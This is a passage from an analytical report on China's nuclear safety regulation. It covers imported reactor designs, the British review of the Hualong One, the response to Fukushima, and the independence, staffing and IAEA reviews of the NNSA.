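These numbers give little idea of how much the Chinese engineers understood. A drawing shows the width of a control rod guide tube, but rarely the reason the designer rejected a wider one. French engineers had faced the same problem. Framatome bought its licence from Westinghouse in 1959, but by the late 1960s French planners doubted that a licence was enough, because Westinghouse sometimes struggled to explain why things had gone wrong. France closed this gap in understanding over some twenty years, partly by placing its engineers in Westinghouse's design teams for long periods, according to Chen and Li.

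China's equivalent was the second phase of Qinshan, which began in 1996. Framatome's engineers helped two Chinese institutes design it, from outline to detailed design. The resulting reactor, the CNP-600, has two cooling loops to Daya Bay's three and about two thirds of its output. Nuclear Engineering International described the reactors as "designed and completely manufactured in China", but listed reactor internals, instruments and parts of the control rod drives that Framatome had supplied. Claims of self-reliance in the trade press and in Chinese sources need to be checked against what foreign companies supplied.

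CGN's CPR-1000, first built from December 2005 in the second phase of Ling Ao, kept Daya Bay's three-loop design and added more than 300 improvements, including a digital control system and measures against severe accidents. Some of the changes followed France's own programme for upgrading its reactors every ten years. EDF, Areva and Alstom gave technical support, but Areva's rights to the French technology made the design hard to export. China built the CPR-1000 in large numbers, which had a safety benefit because operators could check the other plants for a fault found at one. But each change made the French reference plant weaker evidence that the new design was safe, and the NNSA had to assess a combination of changes that no foreign regulator had already licensed.

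### The cost of many codes

By 2010 the NNSA was overseeing reactors that followed French, American, Canadian and Russian codes, as well as the first Qinshan reactor, whose Chinese designers had drawn on several foreign standards. An inspector trained on French welds at Ling Ao could not simply move to Sanmen, because the American code used there has its own rules for qualifying welders and recording repairs. Manufacturers had to keep separate procedures and paperwork for each code. Shanghai factories finished reactor internals for Ling Ao under French rules in 2000, and by 2010 they were making AP1000 components under American rules. Operating experience is also harder to share between plants, because a lesson about a valve at Tianwan may not apply to a different valve at Taishan.

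In the 1970s, EDF chose to build a long series of nearly identical reactors. According to a French account that Chen and Li quote, this made them safer as well as cheaper, because engineers had time to think before they introduced a change and operators knew their systems better. China gave up part of this advantage each time it bought a new type of reactor.

Buying from several countries gave China bargaining power and meant that a fault in one design would not affect all its reactors. It also let NNSA reviewers see how four nuclear industries solve the same problem, an opportunity few regulators have. But for a young regulator with few experienced engineers, the drawbacks probably outweighed these benefits, because learning a fourth code took staff time away from the plants they already knew.

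### Hualong One and the British review

CNNC and CGN had each been developing a successor to the French-derived reactors. After the Fukushima accident, the government demanded newer designs and pressed the two rivals to combine theirs as Hualong One (HPR1000), although each group kept its own version. A reactor with Chinese intellectual property would also be free of French export restrictions.

CGN's version of the Hualong One descends from the Daya Bay design and keeps its three loops, but it has 177 fuel assemblies instead of 157, so each produces a smaller share of the heat. It has three trains of emergency cooling, each in its own building, where Daya Bay has two. The containment has a double wall. If all normal and emergency feedwater to the steam generators fails, water from a tank high on the containment can carry away the heat without pumps. If the core melts, operators can flood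 the outside of the reactor vessel to keep the molten fuel inside.

In January 2017, the British government asked its regulators to assess a UK version of the HPR1000 for a site at Bradwell in Essex. The assessment is voluntary and covers the design before anyone applies to build at a particular site. CGN did most of the design work and wrote most of the safety documents, with support from EDF, which knew British practice. The regulators spent the first ten months on preparation. In the second step, to November 2018, they examined the main safety claims. ONR's *Summary of the Step 2 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2018) reported no fundamental shortfall, but described the organisation behind the application as complex, with two very large companies "from different regulatory backgrounds". In the third step, to February 2020, the regulators tested the arguments for the claims. In the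 last, which took 23 months, they examined the evidence.

According to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), more than 40 specialist inspectors worked on the last step of the assessment. Over the whole assessment, ONR sent 1,681 written queries and made 56 formal observations about possible shortfalls that needed new work. It raised no concerns in its most serious category, which covers problems that could block approval. CGN and EDF made 95 design changes as a result of the assessment, and ONR left 243 findings for a future operator to resolve.

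The most awkward finding was that FirmSys, CGN's digital platform for the system that shuts the reactor down, had "significant shortfalls" against what Britain expects of the highest safety class. CGN identified them in its own comparison. Nobody can test every state that complex software may enter, so the British regulator, ONR, also wants evidence that the developers specified, wrote and checked it to the highest standard. ONR accepted a programme of work to correct the shortfalls, and the future operator would have to ensure it was carried out. CGN also developed a platform without software for the backup protection system, so that one programming error could not disable both systems.

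CGN also turned about 300 valves to face a different way after reviewing what might strike the most important components, and added restraints to stop broken pipes from whipping. It replaced fibrous insulation inside the containment with metal, which is less likely to clog the screens in front of the emergency pumps. The NNSA had already ordered changes to such screens at Chinese plants, whereas the British design removed much of the debris at its source.

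Not all of the 95 changes corrected faults in the Chinese design. Some followed from national policy, such as an on-site store for spent fuel, which China handles differently. British law also requires a designer to keep reducing risk until the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The assessment found the estimated risks to be low, and only one of three overall results was above ONR's stricter objective, by a slight margin.

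The principles used by ONR, the British regulator, are consistent with the IAEA's, from which Chinese rules derive. Both countries could therefore assess the Hualong One against much the same international text, but Britain's interpretation of that text still led to reoriented valves and better evidence for the software. China has published no review of the reactor in comparable detail, so it is hard to tell which of these points NNSA reviewers had raised and which they had accepted.

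The NNSA was now the home regulator. It set up a working group with its British counterparts in September 2017, and it also met ONR and the regulators of Argentina and South Africa in an international group on Hualong One. ONR insisted that this cooperation only supplemented its own assessment, a stricter position than the NNSA could take with the AP1000. The reference plant, Fangchenggang 3, was still being commissioned when the review ended.

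ONR confirmed in February 2022 that the design was suitable for Britain, but nobody has built one there. The British procedure did not oblige CGN to make the same changes to its reactors in China.

### Version 2.0 and "Chinese standards"

CGN presented Hualong One 2.0 to foreign buyers in September 2026. *China's Hualong One 2.0 unveils innovations to boost safety, efficiency* (Sun, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, said that the design "adopts Chinese standards" and that Chinese factories could make all of its key equipment. By then, 11 Hualong One units were in commercial operation in China and abroad, and another 36 had been approved or were under construction.

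The designers told Sun that the reactor would need no operator action for 72 hours after an accident and could sustain itself for seven days. Its key safety functions no longer depend on alternating current, because gravity, natural circulation and compressed nitrogen move the water. The new version also has about 31 per cent less piping, 25 per cent fewer process valves and 21 per cent less building volume in the nuclear island. This leaves fewer parts to fail and inspect, but a smaller building can make it harder to keep safety trains apart, and the newspaper gives no layout to show whether it does here.

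It doesn't specify which Chinese standards the designers used either. The term probably refers mainly to engineering codes, where the change would be largest, since the first Hualong One units relied heavily on RCC-M. A national engineering code is a normal sign of a mature industry. French engineers adapted ASME into RCC-M once they had enough experience to know which parts suited their factories, and Chinese engineers have built far more reactors in recent years than the French. The Chinese codes also borrow a good deal from the French and American ones. A single code would spare the NNSA and the factories some of the work of using several at once.

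Version 2.0 has not changed the requirements above the engineering codes. The NNSA still has to license it under HAF 102, which follows the IAEA's design requirements, so a weld made to a Chinese standard is not in itself a departure from the international rules.

When China imported reactors, EDF's engineers supervised the quality of equipment, Framatome's helped with the calculations and NRC inspectors visited Sanmen. None of them worked for the Chinese government, and some had a commercial or professional interest in finding mistakes early. Most of these people have no reason to be there when the codes, equipment and design are all Chinese, so there is a risk that fewer outsiders will see the work. The NNSA would then be almost alone in checking companies much larger than itself.

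China Daily's *CGN unveils latest nuclear reactor design to global market* (2026) reports that the new generation of FirmSys takes up about 40 per cent less cabinet space, incorporates artificial intelligence models and cuts operators' daily manual work by about 30 per cent. CGN may have corrected the shortfalls it identified during the British review, but these figures cover size and workload, whereas ONR had asked for proof of how well the software was made. It is also unclear whether the AI models only advise staff or also help protect the reactor, which would make such proof much harder to provide.

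Exports may bring back some of the outside scrutiny. A buyer with a strong regulator would ask CGN to show that Chinese welds and control systems are as good as those made to a code the regulator knows, and CGN would have to open its files, as it did in Britain. A buyer without a strong regulator would probably do what China did in 2007 and rely on the exporting country's regulator, which would now be the NNSA.

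## What changed after Fukushima?

In early 2011, China had 13 power reactors in operation and was building about twice as many. *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants* (Liu, 2011) put the operating capacity at 10.8 gigawatts and the target for 2020 at 86. Construction began on nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. Most of the new units were CPR-1000s, the Chinese development of the Daya Bay design, and companies had plans for more than 50 others. Only six of the reactors under construction were newer AP1000s and EPRs.

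In July 2010, foreign reviewers from the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) urged the Chinese government to pass its nuclear laws sooner, given "the rapid development of the nuclear power programme", according to the IAEA's 2016 report.

### The accident and the suspension

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The running reactors shut down as designed, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment, disabling several layers of protection at once. Three cores melted over the following days, and hydrogen from the overheated cladding exploded in the reactor buildings.

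At a meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao on 16 March, the State Council ordered immediate inspections of every nuclear facility and tighter management of running plants. Reactors under construction would be judged by "the most advanced standards", and work on any that fell short had to stop. The government also suspended approvals for new projects until it had a nuclear safety plan. According to the State Council's published text, the freeze included projects still in preliminary work.

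The same meeting declared all of China's running reactors safe, according to Xinhua's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011), although the inspection meant to establish this had not yet begun.

*China Reacts to Fukushima* (Kulacki, 2011), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that industry spokesmen first said the accident would not interrupt China's plans and were then surprised by the scope of the suspension. It also says the government stopped work at plants under construction, which seems to be a mistake. World Nuclear News reports that construction continued throughout the freeze, and that two of the reactors entered operation during it.

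### What the inspectors found

The NNSA ran the inspection with the China Earthquake Administration and the National Energy Administration. The National Energy Administration also plans the expansion of nuclear power, so it had an interest in a good result. More than 300 experts took part, and the work took nine months. According to China's report to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (People's Republic of China, 2012), operators first inspected their own plants, and the designers reported how far each reactor met the rules. The NNSA's technical staff then questioned the operators, and teams went to the plants to check equipment and interview staff. They covered eleven topics, including floods, earthquakes, fire, blackouts and emergency planning.

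The inspectors compared each plant with the rules under which the NNSA had licensed it, current Chinese rules and the latest international standards. They also considered the early lessons from Fukushima. The 2012 report concluded that the operating plants met the rules they were licensed under and "basically" met current Chinese rules and IAEA standards. The IAEA's reviewers omitted the word "basically" when they summarised the results four years later.

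The 2012 report also claimed that Chinese regulations had "fully adopted" the IAEA's standards, although the design and operation codes then in force dated from 2004. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China*, the State Council's safety plan in 2012 aimed to fully incorporate the IAEA standards, which suggests that the claim was inaccurate.

The inspectors found that some plants had no complete guides for severe accidents, which tell staff what to do once a core is melting, such as when to flood the reactor cavity or release pressure from the containment. Only Daya Bay and the third phase of Qinshan had guides to revise, and the other stations had to write new ones. This fits the 1991 design code's weak wording on such accidents.

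The NNSA found that the first Qinshan plant was insufficiently protected against the largest possible storm surge arriving on the highest tide. The plant stands on a wet site, meaning that the worst flood considered in its design would rise above the ground around the buildings, so it depends on its sea wall. Builders began raising the defences in December 2012 and finished at the end of 2013.

The State Council admitted that China had a "relatively weak foundation" in assessing tsunamis, yet inspectors concluded that natural events like those at Fukushima were extremely unlikely at Chinese sites. They could not have been very sure of that with such weak methods. Later research assumed a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in the Manila Trench, off the Philippines, and calculated a wave of about 2.7 metres offshore near Daya Bay. Further calculations and tests with a physical model found no danger to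 the reactors, according to China's 2016 report. These results supported the inspectors' conclusion, but the detailed work on Daya Bay was not due until the end of 2012, a year after the inspection finished.

### Pumps, walls and deadlines

The NNSA sent each plant its own list of changes. The table gives the main changes for plants already running, with the deadlines from the 2012 report.

| Change | Purpose | Deadline |
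|---|---|---|
| Sealing of doors, vents and openings for cables and pipes | Keep floodwater away from pumps and switchgear | End of 2011 |
| Portable generators and pumps | Cool the fuel during a blackout | End of 2011 |
| Better flood defences at Qinshan and a new wall at Tianwan | Hold back storm surges | End of 2013 |
| New or improved hydrogen recombiners | Prevent explosions in the containment | End of 2013 |
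| Severe accident guides | Prepare staff for a melting core | End of 2013 |
| Stronger batteries | Keep instruments and controls working | End of 2013 |
| Probabilistic analysis of floods, earthquakes and other outside events | Estimate how likely they are to damage the core | 2015 |

Plants under construction had to make most of the same changes before they loaded fuel. The other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety called this a good practice at their 2014 review meeting.

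In June 2012, the NNSA issued general technical requirements so that every plant would interpret the orders in the same way. Each site had to have two sets of portable pumping equipment and two portable power supplies, stored in earthquake-resistant buildings at least five metres above the design flood level and more than 100 metres from where staff would use them. Emergency control centres had to limit the radiation dose to people inside to 100 millisieverts over 30 days, five times the average yearly limit for radiation workers.

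The plant must also be able to remove the reactor's heat for six hours without a portable pump. Six hours after shutdown, a reactor like those at Daya Bay still produces more than 20 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 30 tonnes of water an hour. The portable pump has to deliver roughly that much water, and staff would have little time to connect it if the plant's own systems failed sooner.

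These figures came half a year after the deadline for buying the equipment. According to the 2016 report, plants reassessed what they needed and bought more. The early deadline probably wasted some money, but it meant every running plant had some portable equipment in the meantime.

At least one deadline slipped. The 2012 list required operating plants to improve the monitoring and refilling of their spent fuel pools by the end of 2011. The 2016 report lists the same work among the tasks due in 2013 and describes it as finished on schedule. Operators also prepared for accidents in only two units at once, although three cores had melted at Fukushima.

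In February 2012, the NNSA ordered a further test of the running plants, similar to the European Union's stress tests. Analysts assumed that the layers of protection failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and looked for points where slightly more water or shaking would make the damage much worse. They found that the plants could withstand earthquakes at least 1.5 times as strong as the design required. Every plant except the first Qinshan reactor already had a margin against floods, and all had at least eight hours of battery power. Grid power did not return to Fukushima for more than a week, so batteries only give staff time to connect another power source.

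### The 2012 plan and the third generation

The environment ministry, to which the NNSA belonged, put the inspection report and a draft safety plan online in June 2012 and received about 600 comments in two weeks. The comments came from power companies, research institutes, citizens, and groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of Nature. Most were about the plan, and the ministry issued a revised version.

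In October 2012, nineteen months after the freeze, the State Council adopted plans for nuclear safety and development. It would approve only a "small number" of projects a year until 2015, all on the coast, and each new reactor had to meet third-generation safety standards. The environment ministry's next annual report listed 29 reactors under construction, according to Xinhua's *China's operational nuclear reactors safe* (2013), up from 26 in April 2012, so building starts had resumed.

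The coastal rule delayed three inland stations, at Taohuajiang, Xianning and Pengze, each planned with four AP1000s. These were third-generation reactors, so the objection must have been to the sites, not the reactors. The most likely reason is that an accident on a river could contaminate the drinking water of cities downstream, though the government may also have feared local opposition.

"Third generation" is an industry label without one agreed definition. The safety plan made it more specific by requiring that a new reactor's yearly probability of severe core damage be below 1 in 100,000, and that of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1,000,000. If each of today's 65 or so reactors just met the core damage limit, China could expect one such accident in about 1,500 years. The IAEA's safety advisers had long recommended the same core damage limit for future plants, and one ten times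 looser for existing plants.

Engineers estimate these probabilities by multiplying the frequency of a fault by the chance that each protection fails. Suppose, as an illustration, that a plant loses the grid once in ten years, that all its diesel generators fail in one case out of a thousand, and that the remaining cooling fails in one out of a hundred:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

A calculated risk of 0.000001 a year is ten times lower than the limit of 0.00001. But if a flood expected once in 10,000 years would disable both the generators and the remaining cooling, that flood alone adds a risk of 0.0001 a year, ten times the limit. A plant can therefore appear to meet the limit if its analysts have underestimated flooding from the sea. Chinese plants' analyses of external events, such as floods, were not due until 2015.

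The changes are clearer in the equipment. According to the 2016 report, improved second-generation reactors already had hydrogen recombiners, valves that quickly lower the pressure in the reactor circuit, and filtered vents for the containment. Hualong One added passive cooling for the containment and steam generators, and a way to flood the outside of the reactor vessel, all of which would help in a blackout like the one at Fukushima. Third-generation designs still needed changes, so the NNSA had the AP1000s at Sanmen and Haiyang fitted with watertight gates and connections for portable pumps.

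The government applied the rule with some flexibility. China began building nine reactors between 2013 and 2015. None were AP1000s or EPRs, which had all been started earlier, and at most four were Hualong Ones. The others included a Russian reactor at Tianwan and upgraded CPR-1000s at Yangjiang and Hongyanhe, which CGN presented as having the main features of the third generation. The upgraded plants are probably safer than the original design, but the requirement changed practice less than the announcement suggested.

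### Faster with equipment than with rules

China took action at its plants before the IAEA revised its standards. According to an IAEA progress report, the agency's member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011. By then the Chinese inspection had been under way for six months. Chinese plants had to have portable pumps and generators by the end of 2011. In 2016, the IAEA revised its design volume to require connection points for such equipment. Other countries with large fleets were also buying portable equipment in 2011 and 2012, so China was among the faster countries but not unusual.

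In its 2012 safety plan, China aimed for reactors built from 2016 onwards to practically eliminate the possibility of a large radioactive release. The IAEA's design standard of that year already included the idea. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted a similar aim only in February 2015, in the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. Switzerland had proposed a binding amendment to the convention, but the parties agreed on a non-binding declaration instead.

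Under the Vienna Declaration, new plants should be designed and sited to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early radioactive releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Existing plants should undergo regular safety reviews and make reasonable improvements without delay, and national rules should take IAEA standards into account. In response, China cited work it had mostly done already, including its post-Fukushima upgrades and ten-yearly plant reviews. Its new design code of October 2016 made the stricter approach to severe accidents binding, in the same year as the IAEA's revision.

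China was slower with rules that did not concern reactor design. The siting code is the clearest case because it covers floods and tsunamis. The government told the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety in April 2012, and again in June 2016, that it was revising this code. Officials redrafted the 1993 emergency regulation in 2014 but held the new draft back until the legislature had passed a nuclear safety law. The IAEA's 2016 reviewers worried that better protection for the public might therefore take years to become law, although the ministry had improved public information through notices and plans.

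In the 1980s, China wrote its nuclear safety codes before it had a power reactor running. After Fukushima, it changed its plants first, and some of the rules followed years later. This is a better sign than a new code with no changes at the plants, since a sealed cable duct keeps water out whether or not the code mentions it. But a later operator or regional inspector may have only a technical notice from 2012 to rely on.

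### What a costly delay proves

The IAEA's 2016 review team judged that the NNSA had acted "promptly and effectively" after Fukushima. It called the completion of the short- and medium-term changes within three years exemplary, and praised China for including research reactors and fuel factories. The judgement carries some weight because the team included regulators from Canada, Finland, Britain and the United States who knew what their own countries had done. But the team relied largely on interviews and on documents the NNSA supplied. The only power station where it observed regulators at work was Fuqing, which started up after the accident, so it did not inspect the new flood defences at Qinshan. The NNSA planned to re-evaluate the upgrades itself in 2017 or later.

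The team's list of the State Council's four decisions also leaves out the suspension of approvals, the decision that cost the industry most. The team's praise therefore covers the inspections and upgrades, and the suspension has to be judged separately.

The response to Fukushima slowed China's nuclear expansion considerably. At the pace of 2010, builders would have started about fifteen reactors during the nineteen-month freeze. More than 50 planned CPR-1000s had to be redesigned or dropped. By 2016, the government expected 58 gigawatts of running capacity in 2020, a third less than the figure reported before the accident. If the government had wanted the standards only for their reputation, it could have inspected its plants, declared them safe and kept approving new ones.

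Internalising safety standards means following them even when nobody is watching, but in March 2011 many people were watching. Kulacki describes shoppers in east coast cities hoarding salt because they believed its iodine would protect them from radiation. He thought China's leaders feared protests against the Communist Party if a similar accident happened at home. That would explain the speed of the suspension better than a sudden concern for IAEA standards, though fear of an accident is a good reason to make reactors safer. The government also had an industrial reason to prefer newer designs, since it wanted a reactor it could export without French permission.

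After Fukushima, the State Council promised to stop building any reactor that failed the most advanced standards, but work continued on every reactor under construction. In October 2012 it decided that second-generation designs were no longer good enough for new projects, while 15 CPR-1000s were still being built. Finishing them with extra pumps and seals was defensible, because much of the concrete was already in place and few countries would have torn it out. But it also meant that China did not enforce "the most advanced standards" when doing so would have required abandoning half-built plants.

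The cabinet ordered the suspension, and the NNSA carried out most of what followed. The episode therefore shows that China's top leaders would accept a long delay after a frightening accident abroad. In 2010, when builders were starting almost one reactor a month, the NNSA would have had to slow them down without the cabinet's backing.

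## Is the regulator independent and large enough?

When the government suspended approvals for new reactors in 2011, the NNSA was part of the environment ministry. It began in 1984 as an office attached to the State Science and Technology Commission. In 1998 the government merged it into the State Environmental Protection Administration, which became the Ministry of Environmental Protection in 2008 and the Ministry of Ecology and Environment in 2018. One of the ministry's vice-ministers also holds the title of NNSA administrator, and reactor licences are still issued in the NNSA's name. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), an official document described the NNSA of 2008 as "a name rather than a real body".

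The move put the regulator in a ministry that neither builds reactors nor plans the electricity supply. Since 2008 the minister above it has also sat in the cabinet. But the regulator lost control of its own administration. In 2010 the ministry's central offices handled hiring and finances for the NNSA, as for every other department. The vice-minister who ran the NNSA, Li Ganjie, was also in charge of a large ecology department. The headquarters department that oversaw all of China's nuclear facilities had 59 people in twelve divisions.

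The foreign reviewers who came that year often found it hard to work out who reported to whom. The six regional offices, which did most of the inspecting, had no single contact point in Beijing. The reviewers recommended that the government make the NNSA an integrated authority within the ministry. By 2016 the government had split the headquarters department into three. One handled coordination, emergencies and equipment, another handled power plants and research reactors, and the third handled fuel factories, waste and radiation sources. The NNSA still shared its personnel and finance offices with the rest of the ministry.

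### What independence can mean

The IAEA's requirements for governments, like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, call for a regulator that has enough powers, staff and money and is separate from the promoters of nuclear energy. The IAEA also requires that nobody put undue pressure on the regulator's safety decisions. The regulator does not have to be outside the state and can be part of a ministry, provided that people who want more electricity cannot change its safety judgements.

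Independence is hard to achieve in China, where the state owns the companies that run the reactors. The head of CNNC, the company with the longest history and most influence, holds the same vice-ministerial rank as the head of the NNSA, and the Communist Party chooses both. Chinese officials can't normally give orders to a body of equal rank, so the NNSA depends heavily on the legal powers it received in 1986. Li Ganjie, who led the NNSA during the first two IRRS missions, later headed the party's Organisation Department, which selects the leaders of the most important state companies. His career suggests that the NNSA post carries some weight. It also shows that regulators and company heads compete for promotion in the same system, where a vice-minister may be reluctant to make enemies.

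The NNSA can't be independent of the party leadership or refuse a cabinet decision to expand nuclear power. It could still be independent on narrower matters, such as whether a plant may load fuel in March or has to wait until June.

Political leaders can influence regulators in other countries too. Members of the American NRC serve fixed terms, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. But the NRC publishes most of its staff's technical evaluations, so outsiders can often tell when the commissioners have gone against their engineers' advice. China publishes much less, so if a company talked the NNSA out of an objection, there might be no public record of it.

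The 2010 mission found no problem with the NNSA's independence "in terms of reporting in Government structure". The reviewers had looked at the lines of command, which ran to the cabinet through a ministry with no stake in nuclear power. By their account, a technical support body, usually the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center, reviewed a licence application. Headquarters staff studied the review and drafted the licence. The NNSA then put some questions to an advisory committee of about 100 experts, and the vice-minister signed only after a favourable opinion.

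The procedure is sensible, but parts of it were less independent than the conclusion suggests. The IAEA's report calls the committee's members independent in one chapter and lists nuclear power plants among their employers in another. The vice-minister who signed the licences also chaired the committee. Members with links to a facility had to stay out of discussions about it, but the reviewers mention no such rule for experts from another plant of the same company.

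The Center used subcontractors with ties to the operators, and the NNSA's arrangements with its outside support organisations had no formal written basis. By 2016 the NNSA had a written procedure under which outside reviewers declared that they had no conflict of interest, and the National Audit Office checked that the NNSA followed it. The Center had also grown and relied less on outsiders. That growth may have done more for independence than the declarations, since a regulator with too few engineers has to rely on engineers from the industry it regulates.

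China's contacts with the IAEA also went through the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), the government body that promotes the nuclear industry. Only the CAEA sent China's reports on plant events to the IAEA's international database, and the NNSA did not have to contribute. The reviewers feared that foreign regulators would not learn enough about significant events. The NNSA had only about 1.5 per cent of its budget for international work, and administrative rules limited staff travel. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016) reported that the NNSA had since gained direct access to the database and had its own staff at the Chinese mission in Vienna. The CAEA still led the mission there, which the review team considered "not optimal", though it saw no evidence of interference.

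### Three missions

China had invited the IAEA to review its regulator in 2000 and 2004, under an earlier version of its review service. The 2010 team was larger, with 17 regulators from 15 countries and several IAEA staff. It made 39 recommendations, based on IAEA requirements, and 40 suggestions for optional improvements. The main ones concerned staff, money and missing laws. The team also found that the NNSA needed to be better able to check operators' safety calculations by doing its own.

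The follow-up team spent ten days in China in August and September 2016. It closed 30 recommendations and 32 suggestions outright. It closed three more recommendations and six more suggestions because it saw progress and was confident that China would finish the work. It left six recommendations and two suggestions open.

Closing the recommendation on the operators' responsibility for safety took considerable confidence. The 2010 team had wanted the coming nuclear laws to state this responsibility plainly. In 2016 the nuclear safety law was still a draft, and the reviewers had read only the 2013 version because the latest one was not public. They closed the recommendation after Chinese officials assured them that the principle was still in the draft, but left open the broader recommendation to pass the law.

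Five of the eleven foreign regulators on the 2016 team had also taken part in 2010. They knew what the earlier advice had meant, which is useful in a follow-up, but reviewers checking their own advice may be inclined to find that it worked.

The reviewers didn't find progress everywhere. In 2010 both the NNSA and the health ministry supervised workers' radiation doses and kept registers of them, and the two could use different dose levels to trigger an investigation. The reviewers asked for better coordination. Six years later, staff at an irradiation facility told them that a third body, the State Administration of Work Safety, had taken over some of the health ministry's duties without coordinating with the NNSA. The overlap had become more complicated, and two findings about it stayed open. When duties overlap like this, the agencies may give an operator conflicting orders, or each may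 leave a problem to the others.

The 2016 team advised China to hold its next full review within ten years of the first, which meant by July 2020 (IAEA, 2016). It took place in July 2025. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay, but the fleet grew quickly during those five years without a full outside review of its regulator.

Mark Foy, the former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, led the 2025 team. He described the NNSA as "a strong, competent and trusted national regulator". The team visited seven kinds of site, including a power plant and a hospital, and praised the NNSA's use of artificial intelligence to manage knowledge and support decisions. Among other advice, it told the NNSA to write down a process for planning inspections. Experienced inspectors can plan from habit and memory, but this works badly when a regulator is hiring many new ones.

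According to the IAEA, the final report was due about three months after the mission, and the Chinese government planned to publish it. A year later it apparently had not, so outsiders have only the agency's two-page summary. The summary does not give the number of recommendations or list what remained open from 2016, which makes it a weaker basis for judgement than the long reports on the earlier missions.

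The government that invites an IRRS mission helps decide its scope. The regulator prepares by assessing itself, and the reviewers have less than two weeks for interviews and a few site visits, which the host knows about in advance. The reports on the first two missions both warn that the number of findings does not measure a regulator's quality and should not be compared between countries. One reason is that a regulator that openly discusses its weaknesses may receive more findings than one that hides them.

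Missions also have little means of discovering political interference, because Chinese officials are unlikely to tell a foreign team that, for example, a company president telephoned the minister. Reviewers are better at spotting shortages and unclear duties, and their advice on these seems to have had some effect. The NNSA had asked for more staff in its own assessment before the 2010 mission, and the government had promised them. Seventeen foreign regulators then repeated the request in a formal report, which must have made the promise harder for the government to ignore.

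### Counting the staff

The IAEA's 2016 report shows total staff growing from about 320 in 2010 to just over 1,000. Headquarters grew from 59 people to 85, the regional offices from 100 to 331, and the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center from 162 to 600.

The real increase was probably smaller. The 2010 report counted about 200 people in the regional offices and 230 at the Center, or about 490 in total with headquarters, but elsewhere it gives a total of 250. The lower starting figures in the 2016 report may come from an earlier year.

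There is some doubt about the later figures too. By 2010 the government had approved 331 posts for the regional offices and 600 for the Center, and the 2016 report gives exactly these numbers. The NNSA may have filled every post, or it may have given the reviewers the number of approved posts instead of the number of people at work.

The table uses the higher count for 2010 and includes reactors under construction, because they take up a lot of a regulator's time.

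| Year | Reactors operating | Reactors under construction | NNSA staff | Staff per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28 | About 490 | 13 |
| 2016 | 32 | 24 | About 1,020 | 18 |
| 2025 | 59 | 32 | No total in the IAEA's summary | 11 if staff stayed at the 2016 level |

In 2010 the government planned for the NNSA to have a total of 2,000 staff by 2020. That would have given it about 22 people per reactor in 2025. The mission discussed a staff shortage that year, which suggests that the NNSA had not reached 2,000 or that 2,000 was no longer enough.

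The American NRC had about 2,800 employees in 2024 for 94 operating power reactors, or about 30 per reactor. France merged its safety authority with its technical institute in January 2025, and the new body has more than 2,000 people for 57 reactors, or at least 35 per reactor. If the NNSA still had about 1,000 people, it would have roughly 15 for each of the 65 reactors now licensed, and they would also have to oversee reactors under construction.

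These ratios are rough. The French total includes many researchers, and the NRC buys work from national laboratories whose staff it does not count. The Chinese total leaves out the other support organisations and the provincial environmental bureaus, which oversee most radiation sources. Many of China's reactors share a design, so one review can serve several plants. But a new plant needs more attention than an old one that has run steadily for years, and the NNSA oversees far more new plants than the other two regulators. Even with twice its 2016 staff, it would hardly be overstaffed.

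The 2010 reviewers thought that a shortage of experienced regulators would hold back the growth of nuclear power. At the time, the NNSA expected about eight applications for new reactors a year. The shortage would slow growth if the NNSA spent as long on each application as the work required and the companies waited. But a regulator under pressure can also check fewer calculations, or accept more of what a vendor or foreign regulator has already concluded. Reviews then finish on time, and the shortage has no visible effect.

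Independent calculations are probably the easiest part of a review to cut. An operator submits its own analysis of how hot the fuel gets after a pipe bursts. A reviewer can question the assumptions in that analysis, or build a separate model of the plant to see whether it gives the same temperature. Building the model can take specialists months. In a 2010 self-assessment, the NNSA listed independent calculation among its urgent gaps. The IAEA reported that the government had set aside more than a billion yuan to close this gap, for independently tested programs and a laboratory for testing equipment. In 2013 the government's planning commission approved a 749 million yuan research base of about 93,000 square metres for the regulator. Construction started at the end of 2015.

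The annual budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation rose from 11 million yuan in 2010 to 45 million in 2016. Divided among some 1,000 people, the 2016 budget comes to about 45,000 yuan each, which is less than an engineer's yearly pay. The figure therefore almost certainly leaves out salaries and understates the full cost of regulation.

Pay was the other worry in 2010. The nuclear companies were also hiring and paid better, so the NNSA recruited graduates and trained them. By 2016 the pay gap had narrowed, partly because pay at the state-owned plants had been falling, and a vacancy at the NNSA could attract hundreds of applications. This did more to solve the shortage of staff than the shortage of experience, since engineers with fifteen years in a control room do not typically apply for junior government posts.

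### The Nuclear Safety Law

Reviewers had heard of plans for a nuclear safety law since at least 2004. In 2010 Chinese officials expected to pass one within three years. The NNSA wrote a first draft in 2013, and the environment committee of the National People's Congress then wrote its own. Officials told the 2016 mission that the work was difficult because they had to divide duties between ministries, keep military facilities out of the law, and reconcile a new policy of openness with the protection of sensitive information. The legislature passed the law on 1 September 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018.

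The law makes the company that operates a nuclear facility fully responsible for the facility's safety, and makes suppliers and contractors responsible for their own share. The 2016 team had closed the recommendation on this point before the law met it.

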